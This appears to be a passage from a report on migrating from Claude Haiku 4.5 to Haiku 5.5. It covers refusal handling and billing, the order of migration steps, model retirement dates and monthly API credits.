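Haiku 5.5 runs safety classifiers, automatic checks that can decline a request. When this happens, the API marks the reply as a refusal. Anthropic offers no automatic fallback to another model, so the customer's own software has to detect the refusal and either send the request elsewhere or pass it to a person.

When a model runs without thinking, many developers ask it to write out its reasoning before the answer, because this can improve accuracy. Haiku 5.5 may refuse such prompts, so the migration guide tells customers to remove the instruction. Computer security businesses should also test carefully, because KIberblick reports that Haiku 5.5 is stricter than Haiku 4.5 on security topics and that Anthropic still blocks penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

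Anthropic bills refusals that arrive partway through a reply. Since 24 September 2026, it has also billed refusals that arrive before any output if they fall into one of three categories, which include biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Other refusals before any output are free.

If Haiku 5.5 refused 1% of the ten million messages and Anthropic billed every refusal, the input for those refusals would cost about $10. But 100,000 messages would have no label. Sending them to Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $234, or 20% of the new bill, and having employees read them would cost far more.

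Haiku 5.5 also lacks Priority Tier, in which a customer commits to a certain amount of use in return for reserved capacity. A business with such a commitment on Haiku 4.5 has to plan separately for capacity on Haiku 5.5. If it moves its traffic before settling this with Anthropic, it could end up paying for reserved capacity it no longer uses.

### The order of work

A customer can find most problems before they affect many users by switching in this order:

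1. Measure the length of current prompts, including cached text. Those over about 77,000 tokens need separate attention.
2. Recount a sample of prompts for Haiku 5.5 and update output limits and cost estimates. CodeReport Global's *Claude Haiku 5.5 API* (2026) advises against multiplying the old counts by a fixed factor.
3. Test quality at each effort level, starting with low. Low effort suits simple bulk work, but CodeReport Global warns that it can make an agent with a long prompt skip a search or a check.
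4. Move a small part of the traffic, such as 5%, and give it its own API key so that its costs appear separately.
5. Compare the bills, then move the rest if the results hold up.

The tests in step 3 are cheap. Suppose the classification customer has 2,000 correctly labeled messages and runs them all at each of the five effort levels. Even if requests average 1,000 thinking tokens, all 10,000 cost about $6. With 2,000 messages per level, the customer can measure an accuracy of about 95% to within roughly one percentage point. If low effort is as accurate as medium, the customer has no reason to pay for more thinking.

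Moving whole support conversations to Haiku 5.5 is better than moving single messages. Haiku 5.5 can use the earlier thinking in a conversation that began on Haiku 4.5, but the API drops Haiku 5.5's thinking if the conversation moves back to Haiku 4.5.

In step 5, the customer should compare the cost per message instead of the monthly totals, because traffic changes from month to month. Moving 5% of the classification job moves 500,000 messages, which cost $450 on Haiku 4.5. If they cost about $58.50 on Haiku 5.5, the model is using almost no thinking tokens. If they cost about $108.50, it is averaging 200 thinking tokens per message, and the customer could try lower effort.

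Customers can export their usage by model and API key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers. Since 29 October, they have also been able to retrieve costs automatically through the Usage and Cost Analytics API. Neither includes what customers spend elsewhere on refused requests and wrong answers, so they have to add those costs themselves. CodeReport Global likewise recommends comparing the cost per successful result.

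### How long Haiku 4.5 will remain available

As of 3 December 2026, Haiku 4.5 was still active and Anthropic had not announced its retirement, although the earliest retirement date Anthropic had set, 15 October 2026, had passed. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, so even if it had given notice on 3 December, Haiku 4.5 would have remained available until at least 1 February 2027.

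Anthropic may soon announce a retirement date for Haiku 4.5, the only model of its generation still without one. It retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. In 2025, Anthropic announced Haiku 3.5's retirement 65 days after releasing its replacement, Haiku 4.5. The same interval after Haiku 5.5's release would end on 11 December 2026, though one earlier case is weak evidence of a schedule.

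These dates apply to the services Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own dates, which customers there can check with the provider. Once a model retires, requests to it fail.

A business that stays on Haiku 4.5 therefore only postpones the work of switching. Each month of delay costs the classification customer between $6,830 and $7,830. Delay costs the contract customer less, about $3,150 a month, so that customer might reasonably shorten its prompts first.

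### Monthly API credits

On the day it released Haiku 5.5, Anthropic announced monthly API credits for some Claude app subscribers. Willison lists the amounts as $100 for Max 5x, $200 for Max 20x and up to $500 for a Team plan, shared among the team's users. For Max subscribers, the credits equal the subscription price.

The subscriber has to claim the credits by linking the plan to an API account. API use then draws on these credits before any the subscriber has bought, and unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says the credits also cover Claude Managed Agents, and agents that a subscriber builds with Anthropic's software kit and runs with an API key. They don't cover Claude Code or the Claude app.

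The credits apply to every model, including Haiku 4.5, so they aren't part of the saving from switching. The largest credit is $500 a month, while the classification customer saves up to $7,830 by switching. That credit would cover 43% of the customer's new bill of $1,170, but only about 4% if the customer had ten times as many messages.

Smaller users benefit more. At the first bill's rates with thinking turned off, $100 pays for about 850,000 classifications a month, so a Max subscriber with a modest workload might pay nothing beyond the subscription.
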